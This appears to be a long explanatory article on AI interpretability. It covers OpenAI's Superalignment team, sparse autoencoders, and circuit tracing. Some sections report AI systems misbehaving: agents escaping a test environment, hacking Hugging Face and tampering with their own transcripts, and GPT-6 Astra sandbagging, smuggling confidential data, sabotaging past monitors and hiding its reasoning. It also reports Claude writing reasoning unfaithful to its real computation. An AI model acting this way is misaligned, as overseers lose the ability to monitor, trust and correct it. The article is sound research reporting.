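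The results were much weaker when the task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, the task closest to how developers align models. Burns and colleagues also gave two reasons the experiment may be too easy. GPT-4 was trained on text written by people, which already included human-level work of the kind the researchers wanted to elicit, whereas superhuman work might not appear in any training data. A future model may also be very good at predicting what people will say, including their mistakes, so it could learn to imitate its supervisors' errors instead of correcting them. The researchers presented their methods as proofs of concept and did not recommend using them yet.

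The same month, OpenAI and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, announced $10 million for outside research. The *Superalignment Fast Grants* offered between $100,000 and $2 million to academic labs, nonprofits and individual researchers, and one-year fellowships of $150,000 to graduate students. OpenAI named interpretability as one of the subjects, with an "AI lie detector" as a possible application.

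The team's main interpretability release was *Transformer Debugger* (Mossing, Bills and colleagues), a tool for investigating circuits in small language models. A user picks a prompt and asks why the model chose one token over another. The tool finds the components that contributed most to the choice. These can be neurons, attention heads (the parts that move information between tokens) or features from a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features. The tool then shows an automatically written explanation of what activates each component and traces the connections between components. The user can also change a component while the model runs and see how the output changes.

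OpenAI demonstrated the debugger on a circuit that researchers already knew, in the smallest version of GPT-2. The circuit completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The debugger brought OpenAI closer to its May 2023 goal of explaining whole circuits automatically, because it let researchers use machine-written explanations while investigating a circuit. It sped up research that OpenAI wanted models to take over, but a person still had to choose the question, decide which connections to follow and work out what the circuit was doing.

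OpenAI published the team's larger-scale work, a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features for GPT-4, in June 2024, after the team had disbanded. Willison (2024) noted in *Extracting Concepts from GPT-4* that two of the paper's nine authors were Sutskever and Leike, who had just left.

### The end of the team

The interpretability group had started to lose people that winter. William Saunders, who designed the scoring for the neuron explanations and later managed the four people working on the debugger, wrote in a forum post under the name William S. that he had resigned on 15 February 2024. Sutskever and Leike left in mid-May. Leike wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build artificial general intelligence that was safe and beneficial, according to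 Fortune (2024).

On 17 May OpenAI told Bloomberg that it would no longer keep Superalignment as a separate team and was integrating the group more deeply across its research, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist’s Exit* (2024). The company reassigned the team's remaining members, about 25 people. It named another co-founder, John Schulman, as scientific lead for alignment, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Dissolves ‘Superalignment Team,’ Distributes AI Safety Efforts Across Organization*.

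Four days later Kahn reported that the team had never received anything close to 20% of the compute, citing about six anonymous people familiar with its work. They said the team had to rely on OpenAI's ordinary compute budget, which the company reassesses every quarter, and that managers routinely turned down its requests for extra capacity between reviews. Five of them said the problem got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members briefly removed Sam Altman as chief executive. Another said the team had been short of compute from the start. One source said the shortage had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

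OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions, but Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike on X. They thanked him and wrote that OpenAI had to keep raising its safety work "to match the stakes of each new model". They mostly emphasized rigorous testing of models under development. In Kahn's account, the reply gave no figure for the team's compute.

It is reasonable to conclude that OpenAI did not keep the pledge as its own team understood it, although the wording was too loose to prove a breach. The strongest defence of OpenAI is that the four years were not over, so a small first-year share would be consistent with the slowest reading of the pledge. There was also a reasonable case for using most of the compute late, since the automated researcher would need a lot of it once it existed, and Leike said in 2023 that the team still had to work out how to use the compute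 wisely. But this doesn't explain why OpenAI turned down the team's requests, and Leike's schedule required most of the research in the first two years. The sources' account also agrees with what Leike wrote under his own name.

More people left over the summer. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, listed Collin Burns, Schulman, and Jeffrey Wu and Steven Bills, who had worked on the neuron explanations and the debugger. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI and a critic of the company, told Goldman that only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence remained. He also said some former Superalignment members were doing similar work on other teams. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems" and believed in its scientific approach to risk.

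At least four of the debugger's 11 contributors had left OpenAI by the end of August 2024. Leike joined Anthropic in May, and Schulman followed in August. Cammarata has since moved to Goodfire. The departures affected interpretability in particular, because the people who left had built the methods and tools that OpenAI's plan relied on.

### Smaller interpretability projects

OpenAI continued to do interpretability research. Three of the debugger's contributors, Dan Mossing, Tom Dupré la Tour and Leo Gao, worked on its two most prominent interpretability papers of 2025.

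*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, studied how fine-tuning GPT-4o on code with deliberate security holes leads it to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to compare the model's features before and after this training. Several features that became more active seemed to represent a kind of character, and the one with the strongest effect represented a "toxic persona". Its activity helped predict whether a model would misbehave. Training the model on a few hundred examples of good behaviour was enough to restore it.

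This was close to what OpenAI had planned in 2023, on a small scale. The researchers took models they had made misaligned and found problematic internals. But they already knew the models were misaligned, and they had copies from before the training to compare them with. The automated search in the 2023 plan would have had neither advantage with a new model whose problem was unknown.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues instead trained models to be easier to understand. They forced most of the weights in a small language model to zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They then removed everything a particular task didn't need, which often left a circuit simple enough for a person to follow.

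Models with fewer connections were less capable than others of the same size. Using larger models reduced this loss, but the researchers had trouble keeping circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters, far fewer than a frontier model has. The work builds on OpenAI's 2023 finding that design choices affect how easy neurons are to explain. It does much less to automate interpretability, because its main contribution is a simpler model to interpret.

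### Reading what the model writes

OpenAI did automate oversight of its models' written reasoning on a very large scale. Its newer models produce a chain of thought, text in which they work through a problem before or while they answer. Another model can read that text and flag signs of misbehaviour. No one has to find the right unit of analysis or label millions of features, because the reasoning is usually already in English. But this is still a black-box method, and works only as long as the text reflects what the model is doing.

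In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later deployed a monitoring system that it said would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

The investigators seem to have used no evidence from model internals. James Henry, who develops probes that read concepts from activations, reports in *Unread, Not Unreadable* (2026) that the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" appear in neither of the two main reports, a 91-page one by the independent evaluator METR and a 51-page one by OpenAI. A search for three words could miss an analysis that used other terms. But METR also wrote that it could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI had told it the company's own researchers couldn't either, which would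 have ruled out new experiments on the model's internals.

The investigators relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written, which was a weak point because the agents had looked for ways to edit or delete their own transcripts. METR found successful small alterations in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated and could not rule out that it had missed more skillful ones. Activations recorded during the incident might have provided a check on the text, though Henry acknowledges that interpretability tools for such long episodes are immature.

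### GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor

In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its main monitoring method was becoming less reliable. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for OpenAI's new flagship model, compares Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In each test, Astra or Sol did a task and a monitor answered a question about what the model had done, such as whether a hint had influenced its answer. The monitor saw only the chain of thought, only the actions and outputs, or everything. The scoring counted both missed problems and false alarms, so a monitor could not do well by flagging every case.

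Monitors did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning, whether they saw only the chain of thought or everything. This was mainly because Astra wrote less, and sometimes nothing. When its reasoning was as long as Sol's, much of the gap closed, except in some tests where something OpenAI had planted in the task changed Astra's answers. In those tests, Astra's written reasoning justified the answer as if it had been reached independently, without mentioning the influence.

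Monitors that saw only the models' actions did better on Astra than on Sol, but this did not always mean that Astra behaved better. In one test, both models smuggled confidential figures into a document. Astra usually put them in conspicuous encoded comments, while Sol used subtler methods such as acrostics. OpenAI concluded that Astra was worse at hiding the figures but no less inclined to smuggle them.

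Astra can also control its chain of thought much better than Sol or GPT-5.5. OpenAI gave the models ordinary test questions along with an instruction about how to reason, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. Among chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. In one example, OpenAI asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told the model to think about anything else. Astra's chain of thought described sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, and Astra then gave the right answer.

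The question about the official was easy, and OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning for a hard task inside unrelated text. Astra may therefore be able to evade monitoring mostly on tasks it can do without writing anything down. But it can do far more such tasks than earlier models. The system card cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggesting that the length of tasks a model can do without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold.

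Most of the evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes from tests in which OpenAI told it to. In these tests, it could deliberately underperform on an evaluation without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage without triggering the most urgent alert in OpenAI's monitoring system. A stricter monitor built for the sabotage test, with access to everything the model did, caught almost every attempt. But in one evaluation, Astra sometimes shortened its reasoning enough to escape a monitor merely because OpenAI had mentioned that one was present.

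OpenAI released Astra anyway, mainly because other tests indicated that it was better aligned than Sol. In one, OpenAI reran 54,218 of its staff's past coding tasks with both models. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol 73. However, OpenAI judged misbehaviour from the chain of thought, so a model that writes less about what it is doing could get fewer flags without behaving better. Other results don't have this weakness. In 55.4% of runs on a set of extremely hard hacking tasks, Sol attacked off-limits systems that OpenAI had planted as bait, while Astra never did.

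Even a test that counts actions can mislead if the model recognises it as a test. Researchers call such recognition "evaluation awareness". The safety lab Apollo Research found that Astra mentioned being tested in 50.6% of samples at its highest reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its own tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

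OpenAI does not know why the chain of thought became easier for Astra to control. Rewarding or penalising the reasoning itself during training could have taught the model to hide things, but OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not do so significantly. It found that Astra's control increased during reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, along with its ability to do tasks without written reasoning. If the two go together, the problem may get worse simply because models get more capable.

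OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a summary published with the system card, calls for auditing techniques "beyond examining the model's chain of thought". The system card says OpenAI is investigating alternatives, including activation monitoring, which looks for warning signs in a model's activations while the model works. OpenAI also said it would not accept a further loss of monitorability "beyond a limit", which it did not specify, unless it had new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. In effect, OpenAI had returned to its reason for including problematic internals in the 2023 plan, about ten months before that plan's original deadline, but this time it gave no date.

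### Outside assessors

Outside organisations may now take over part of the work. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, and in November 2025 it described how outside teams use their own methods to test, for example, whether a model can deceive people or resist oversight. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced a closer arrangement with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

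Two of the four, Transluce and Goodfire, have done some of the most important recent work on automated interpretability. How well they can check OpenAI's models will depend largely on whether the agreed scopes include access to the models' activations. If they had only transcripts, they would face the same problem as the investigators of the July incident.

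## Labelling millions of features by machine

An assessor with access to a model's activations still needs a way to interpret them. In 2023 and 2024, much of the interpretability field hoped that sparse autoencoders would provide one. A sparse autoencoder doesn't need a preset list of concepts, but the features it finds are numbered directions without names. Dictionaries of features soon had millions of entries, so the labs used language models to name the features and check the names.

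### From activations to features

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, give the version that Anthropic started with. It has two layers. The encoder takes an activation x, which is a list of numbers, and calculates how active each feature is. The decoder tries to rebuild x from those feature activations alone:

fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ

Here fᵢ is the activation of feature i, and dᵢ is the feature's direction. The weights wᵢ determine what the encoder looks for, while b and cᵢ are constants. Training adjusts all of these except fᵢ, which follows from them, to make the loss as small as possible over billions of activations:

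loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The squared term is the reconstruction error, the distance between the real activation and the rebuilt one. The sum is the sparsity penalty, which discourages using many features at once, and λ sets the penalty's weight.

In the layer with two neurons, the three directions 120 degrees apart could represent French (1, 0), code (−0.5, 0.87) and medicine (−0.5, −0.87). A French sentence might produce the activation (4, 0). The table shows three possible descriptions of that activation, with λ = 1 and the constant b = 0.

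| French | Code | Medicine | Rebuilt activation | Reconstruction error | Sparsity penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 | (4, 0) | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | (4, 0) | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 3.5 | 0 | 0 | (3.5, 0) | 0.25 | 3.5 | 3.75 |

The descriptions (4, 0, 0) and (5, 1, 1) both rebuild the activation perfectly, because equal amounts of all three directions cancel out. Only the penalty gives the single-concept description a lower loss. The description with the lowest loss in the table slightly understates French, a known side effect of the penalty, which shrinks feature activations towards zero.

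Strengths are harder to recover when concepts occur together. A French text about code, with a strength of 4 for each concept, produces the activation (2, 3.46). An encoder using the same three directions measures only 2 for each, because the two concepts' directions partly oppose each other. The method therefore relies on each passage involving only a few of the concepts a model represents.

Researchers typically label a feature by showing a language model some texts that activate it strongly and others that don't, and asking what the activating texts have in common (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025, *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*). A model then marks whether other texts contain that concept, and the researchers measure how well the marks agree with the feature's real activations. This is a variant of OpenAI's explain, simulate and score method.

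### Anthropic's test on a tiny model

Bricken and colleagues began with a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion of its activations, and studied one with 4,096 features most closely. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues developed the approach independently, outside the large labs, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2024).

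One of Anthropic's features responded to Arabic script. Arabic script made up only 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens that activated the feature and 98% of those that activated it strongly. The neuron whose activity most closely matched the feature's responded to a mixture of non-English languages, so someone studying only neurons would have missed the feature.

To find out whether such features were typical, one of the researchers scored features and neurons without knowing which was which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form a hypothesis about it. The median feature scored 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The work was slow and covered only 162 features and neurons.

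Claude did the larger comparison. It wrote an explanation of each feature from examples, then predicted the feature's activation on 540 tokens it had not seen. Half of the test passages ranged from those that barely activated the feature to those that activated it most. That made the test harder than OpenAI's, in which GPT-4 mostly had to distinguish a neuron's strongest activity from none. Claude still predicted activations significantly better for features than for neurons.

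In another test, Claude used its explanations to judge which tokens a feature or neuron makes the model more likely to produce next. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. OpenAI's explanations had not covered these effects.

The features also seemed to reflect the model and not just its training text. When the researchers shuffled the model's weights and trained a new autoencoder, many of the resulting features responded to a single token, and the team could make little sense of the others.

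Measuring how much of the model the labels explained was harder. Replacing the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction preserved 79% of the layer's contribution to the model's predictions, or 94.5% with the largest autoencoder. But those figures measure the features rather than their labels, and a feature can contribute to the predictions even if its label is wrong. A proper test would replace each feature's activation with one predicted from its label. Bricken and colleagues estimated that doing this for 100,000 features on one 4,096-token text would cost $12,500 to $25,000 at the prices of the time.

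They also found that features split as the dictionary grows. A dictionary of 512 features had one that responded to base64, a way of writing computer files as letters and digits, and a dictionary of 4,096 had three. One responded mostly to letters and another mostly to digits. The third puzzled the researchers until they decoded some examples and found that it responded to base64 that encoded ordinary text. A language model shown the same examples could easily have labelled all three "base64". Splitting means that a model may have no fixed number of features to label, because a larger dictionary can always split them further.

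### Millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet

It was still unclear whether the method would work on a model that people used. In May 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on activations from the middle of the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations.

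The best-known feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. When the team set this feature to ten times its highest normal value, Claude described itself as the bridge. This is better evidence than a high label score because it shows that the feature affects what the model writes.

By then a stronger model, Claude 3 Opus, could judge labels more directly. The team gave it a label and a text that activated the feature, and it rated the match from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (the label clearly identifies the text). Opus rated about 1,000 activating texts for each of four features. Texts that activated a feature strongly nearly always matched its label, while those that activated it weakly often matched less well. The team had picked these four features because they were easy to interpret, so it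 also compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons. The features again did significantly better, both on this rating and when Opus predicted activations from its own explanations.

The rating can detect features that are active on the wrong text, but not features that stay inactive when their concept is present. Templeton and colleagues said they had no rigorous way to measure such failures at scale, because it is hard to generate unbiased examples of a concept. OpenAI's best neuron explanations had often failed because the neuron stayed inactive on text that fit the explanation.

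People also still did the most careful labelling. One feature was active on a misspelled variable name in Python code. The team found that it also responded to similar mistakes in two other programming languages and to division by zero, but not to a typo in an English sentence, and concluded that it represented errors in code. Suppressing it made Claude predict the output of a faulty program as if the fault weren't there. A labeller that reads one batch of examples and writes a phrase doesn't run such experiments, and automating them had to wait for AI agents.

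Other features included some for deception, power-seeking and security flaws. Templeton and colleagues warned against inferring much from them, since a model can represent lying without lying.

### How much the dictionary covered

Set against Amodei's estimate of a billion or more concepts, the 30 million features that Anthropic had found covered at most 3%.

The true share was probably lower. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were "dead", meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. That leaves about 12 million working features, or roughly 1% of a billion. Amodei's 30 million seems to include the dead features. Because features split, the number of concepts is also uncertain, so both percentages are rough.

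Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the team found features for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had its own feature depended mostly on how often it appeared in the training data. As a rule of thumb, finding a feature for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens requires a dictionary of about a billion working features.

This matters for safety because a dangerous tendency might show up only rarely, and a dictionary of 12 million features could easily miss it. The gap may be somewhat less serious because several features can represent a concept together. For example, a feature for "in New York state" and another for "large city that isn't a capital" would be enough to identify New York City. But a reviewer who searches the labels for a concept won't find it if it is represented only by such a combination.

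### Sixteen million features in GPT-4

OpenAI's 16-million-feature dictionary for GPT-4 followed in June 2024. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) replaced the sparsity penalty with an encoder that keeps only the k most active features for each token and sets the rest to zero, so training minimises only the reconstruction error. This avoids the shrinkage in the table above. With some other changes to training, it also left only 7% of the features dead. By that count, OpenAI had about 15 million working features, more than Anthropic got from a dictionary twice the size.

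The researchers wanted better evidence of quality than a low reconstruction error, so they used four other measures:

- how much GPT-4's predictions suffer when the reconstruction replaces the real activations
- whether single features match concepts that people would expect to find, using 61 sets of labelled text
- whether a simple explanation covers everything that activates a feature and nothing else
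- whether switching off a feature affects only a few of the model's next-token predictions

The replacement test gave the most discouraging result. The autoencoder scored 98.2% on the usual measure, which compares the reconstruction with wiping out the activations altogether, but wiping them out is so destructive that even a poor reconstruction scores well. Gao and colleagues therefore measured the loss in terms of training compute. A model that predicts text as well as GPT-4 does with the reconstruction in place would take only about 10% of the computing used to train GPT-4, so by this measure the autoencoder lost a great deal.

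The explanation test addressed the weakness that Huang and colleagues had found in OpenAI's 2023 scoring. One feature was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an explanation covering every "stop" still scored highly. Such errors become more serious as dictionaries grow, because features become more specific. Catching them requires many simulations on text where the feature is inactive, which Gao and colleagues found too expensive with GPT-4. They instead used a cheaper program that describes features as patterns of words, and tested it on a small GPT-2 model. The program can't express an idea like "human imperfection", the kind of concept OpenAI highlighted when it presented GPT-4's features.

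OpenAI said in its announcement that many features had no clear pattern or were sometimes active on text unrelated to their usual concept, and that it had no good way to check its interpretations. It thought that fully mapping a frontier model might take billions or trillions of features. Even then, features from one point in the model would not show how the model computes them or uses them later.

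### Google DeepMind's negative results

By 2025 researchers had labelled many features but had little proof that the features were useful. In March, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*, which tested sparse autoencoders on a practical task. They reasoned that if these would eventually help with ambitious goals such as detecting deception, they should already make some task easier.

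The task was to detect whether a user is asking a chatbot for help with something harmful. The team used Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, and trained detectors on 4,046 harmful and harmless prompts. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, text meant to trick a model into complying, and some harmless ones looked dangerous, such as a request to count the words in a harmful instruction. The team tested whether the detectors worked on unfamiliar material with another 3,850 prompts, which came from other datasets and contained different tricks.

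The baseline was a linear probe, which multiplies each number in an activation by a weight and adds up the results. It learns the weights from labelled examples and involves no dictionary. The competing detectors used one or a few features from a sparse autoencoder. The team expected these detectors to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a linear probe can pick up coincidences in its training data and a detector limited to a few meaningful concepts should be less prone to this.

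Instead, the linear probe did better on unfamiliar prompts. It scored 0.999 on them and 1.0 on the training prompts, where 1.0 means ranking every harmful prompt above every harmless one. No single feature could fit even the training prompts. A combination of about 20 features handled the training prompts almost perfectly but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

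The team also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstructions. On unfamiliar prompts, these probes scored 0.048 lower than probes trained on the original activations, or 0.039 lower after the extra chat training. On familiar prompts, the difference was less than 0.003. The autoencoder had discarded information that the probes needed mainly in new situations, where a safety monitor is most likely to be tested.

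Smith and colleagues could not explain the result. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of the model's concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would work poorly. The dictionary may also have missed the right concepts, or included coincidences along with them.

They also found a flaw in the usual way of grading machine-written labels. Researchers often give every feature's score equal weight in the average. But a dictionary could have 99% of its features each respond to one rare pair of words, while the remaining 1% are unintelligible but do nearly all the reconstruction. Its average score would be excellent, yet almost everything the autoencoder did would remain unexplained. The team recommended also weighting features based on how often they are active.

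Other groups got similar results. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested features on 113 classification tasks, including with scarce or mislabelled data, where they thought features should help. They found no consistent advantage over simple methods. In an informal account, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they report that features repeatedly looked promising until the team tried harder to find a good baseline.

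DeepMind's team decided to make basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, as part of a wider change in its aims. The team thought the field had probably put too much into the method, but kept it for investigating puzzling behaviour.

### Finding what nobody thought to look for

Some researchers, including Sam Marks of Anthropic, thought DeepMind had tested the wrong thing. Marks argued that even a perfect dictionary might not produce better classifiers. He thought the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, so its result was stronger evidence against using interpretability for this task than against sparse autoencoders. Neel Nanda of DeepMind replied that harmful intent is a concept people care about, so the size of the gap still reflected badly on the features, though he would have been satisfied if they had come close.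 He added that many results had changed his mind, not just this one.

I find it hard to fault either point, but the task did leave sparse autoencoders little chance to shine

, because no method can improve much on a score of 0.999.

Peng and colleagues offer a broader defence of sparse autoencoders. In the studies with negative results, the researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change. A linear probe trained on labelled examples of a known concept can use everything in the activation, whereas a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction contains less information. But sparse autoencoders can find concepts that nobody has thought of, which a probe can't do. Peng and colleagues cite successes of this kind, such as finding which themes predict whether people click on a headline.

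In DeepMind's own experiment, one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a detector could have done well just by spotting question marks. The team fixed the data before running the comparison, which also helped the linear probe. However, Kantamneni and colleagues found similar dataset flaws without using sparse autoencoders, so the autoencoders may only make such flaws easier to find.

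The distinction matters for the labs' plans because OpenAI's search for "problematic internals" and Amodei's "brain scan" are both meant to find problems that nobody has specified in advance. OpenAI's discovery of a "toxic persona" feature in 2025 was a modest success of this kind. But discovery depends more on automated labels than detection does. Someone testing for a known problem can check a feature against examples, while someone browsing millions of labels will probably pass over a dangerous feature whose label sounds harmless. The dictionary must also contain the concept.

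Marks attributed only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to finding unanticipated problems. He was more interested in cases where people know what worries them but can't collect examples that isolate it. For instance, it may be hard to build a dataset that distinguishes a model giving the answer it believes from one giving the answer it thinks people believe. He also agreed that anyone who had hoped for a complete and accurate inventory of a model's concepts should now expect less.

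### What replaced the early dictionaries

The dictionaries of 2023 and 2024 are now mostly of historical interest. Many dictionaries now keep a fixed number of features active, as OpenAI's did. For tracing circuits, many researchers have moved to transcoders, which use activations from one layer to predict the output of a later one. Others have gone back to studying neurons, and some newer methods skip the dictionary and train a model to turn an activation directly into text.

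Anthropic still uses sparse autoencoders, mainly to investigate behaviour that has already raised concern. According to Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, its researchers typically start with a troubling transcript, look for important features that were active in it, and use those features to monitor other transcripts or trace the model's computation. Features for distress and for evaluation awareness have been useful in this way.

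Choosing which features to read has replaced labelling them as the bottleneck. Even a short transcript can produce thousands or millions of feature activations, many of which concern grammar or particular words. Der and colleagues tried averaging the model's activations over a whole message before training the autoencoder. If 100 features are active on each token, a 1,000-token message produces 100,000 feature activations with the ordinary method and 100 with theirs.

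In one example, a user asks for the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9, and the model answers 95 instead of 88. The strongest ordinary features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest averaged feature concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. In a preliminary test on a small open model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the averaged features as the better description of the whole message 77% of the time. The averaged features were worse at capturing detail. Claude identified the right message out of ten 74% of the time using them, and 95% of the time using ordinary features.

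## Tracing circuits, and the turn away from full reverse-engineering

In March 2025 Anthropic published two papers on tracing how a model's features work together to produce an answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) described the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight commercial model at the time. The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the features that are active while a model processes one prompt, with arrows from each feature to the features it affects.

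### Building the graph

The researchers wanted to know whether Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin" by first identifying Texas, or has memorised the answer. To find out, they trained a cross-layer transcoder, a more readable replacement for the model's neurons.

Like other transcoders, it predicts what a block of neurons will output from what goes in, using a small number of features. In the cross-layer version, a feature reads the model's running state at one layer and can add to the output of that layer and every later one:

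a(ℓ) = JumpReLU( E(ℓ) x(ℓ) )

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

Here x(ℓ) is the running state at layer ℓ, a(ℓ) lists the feature activations there, and ŷ(ℓ) is the transcoder's prediction of what the layer's neurons output. JumpReLU turns any value below a threshold into zero. As with a sparse autoencoder, training sets the matrices E and D to reduce the prediction error while penalising the use of many features. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features across all layers.

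The imitation is rough. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the neurons in a small 18-layer research model with their largest transcoder, the most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. They left out tokens that the original model got wrong or predicted with more than 80% confidence, so the figure would probably be higher on ordinary text.

To study one prompt, the researchers add any difference between the transcoder's output and the real neurons' output back into the imitation as an "error node", which nobody can interpret. They also copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine how much information each token takes from earlier ones. These changes guarantee that the imitation gives exactly the same output as the original, so the match is no evidence that the two reach the answer in the same way.

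With the attention patterns fixed, the direct influence of one feature on another is a simple product:

influence of s on t = activation of s × weight from s to t

A feature's total input, before the threshold is applied, is the sum of the influences on it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "Texas" feature has an activation of 5 and connects with a weight of 0.6 to a feature that makes the model say "Austin". It then contributes 5 × 0.6 = 3. If a "say a capital" feature contributes 2 and "Dallas" contributes 1 directly, the total is 6, and half of it comes from "Texas".

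Only about a hundred features are active on each token, but even a short prompt can produce millions of connections between them. A program therefore prunes the graph, keeping the features and connections that most affect the answer. This typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. A researcher examines it in an interactive viewer, labels the important features and groups similar ones by hand.

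The simplified Dallas graph contains the chain that Amodei described, from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin", and also direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin". Haiku seems to reason in two steps and use a memorised shortcut at the same time.

### Testing it on the real model

All of this describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues treated the graph as a hypothesis and tested it on Haiku itself. They made the activations of a group of features negative and recorded what changed. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but left "say a capital" largely unaffected, and Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", Haiku completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

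The researchers then ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and identified the features that represented California. When they suppressed the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". Features for some places that aren't US states had to be activated more strongly, perhaps because they fit the circuit less naturally.

This is good evidence that the "Texas" step is real, because the researchers chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects. But the way they apply a change guarantees that some of its direct effects on other features will agree with the graph, whatever the real model does. Lindsey and colleagues therefore gave most weight to changes in the model's answers.

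The method also produced results the researchers had not expected. They set out to show that Claude improvises its rhymes, but found that it often has candidate rhyming words active before it starts a line. In another case, described in Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers gave Claude a hard maths problem and a wrong hint about the answer. Its written working looked like a calculation, but the graph showed that it had worked backwards from the hint to find steps that would lead to that answer. A monitor that reads only the chain of thought could easily miss this.

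### Hours of work for a few dozen words

Lindsey and colleagues estimated that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are the successes, and even in those the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model was doing. They found features for planned words in only about half the poems studied, and could not tell whether Claude had not planned ahead in the others or the transcoder had missed the features.

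Reading a graph was slow, too. A trained researcher could sometimes spot the key mechanism in under ten minutes, but usually needed one to two hours to get the overall picture, plus more time for follow-up tests. Anthropic put the human effort at a few hours for prompts of only tens of words, while a modern model's chain of thought can run to thousands. Amodei expected a model to contain millions of circuits. At two hours each, the first million would take one person about 1,000 working years, even if every attempt succeeded.

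The researchers said that, as a result, they might "get lucky" and catch a problem in a safety audit, but there was a very significant chance of missing the computation that mattered. They considered finding nothing only a modest reason to think a model safe.

### What has been automated

When Amodei wrote in April 2025 that Anthropic was working to automate finding circuits, much of the process was already automated. Programs computed and pruned the graph, and language models could draft labels for features. Researchers spent their time choosing prompts worth studying, grouping features, deciding which paths mattered and designing the tests.

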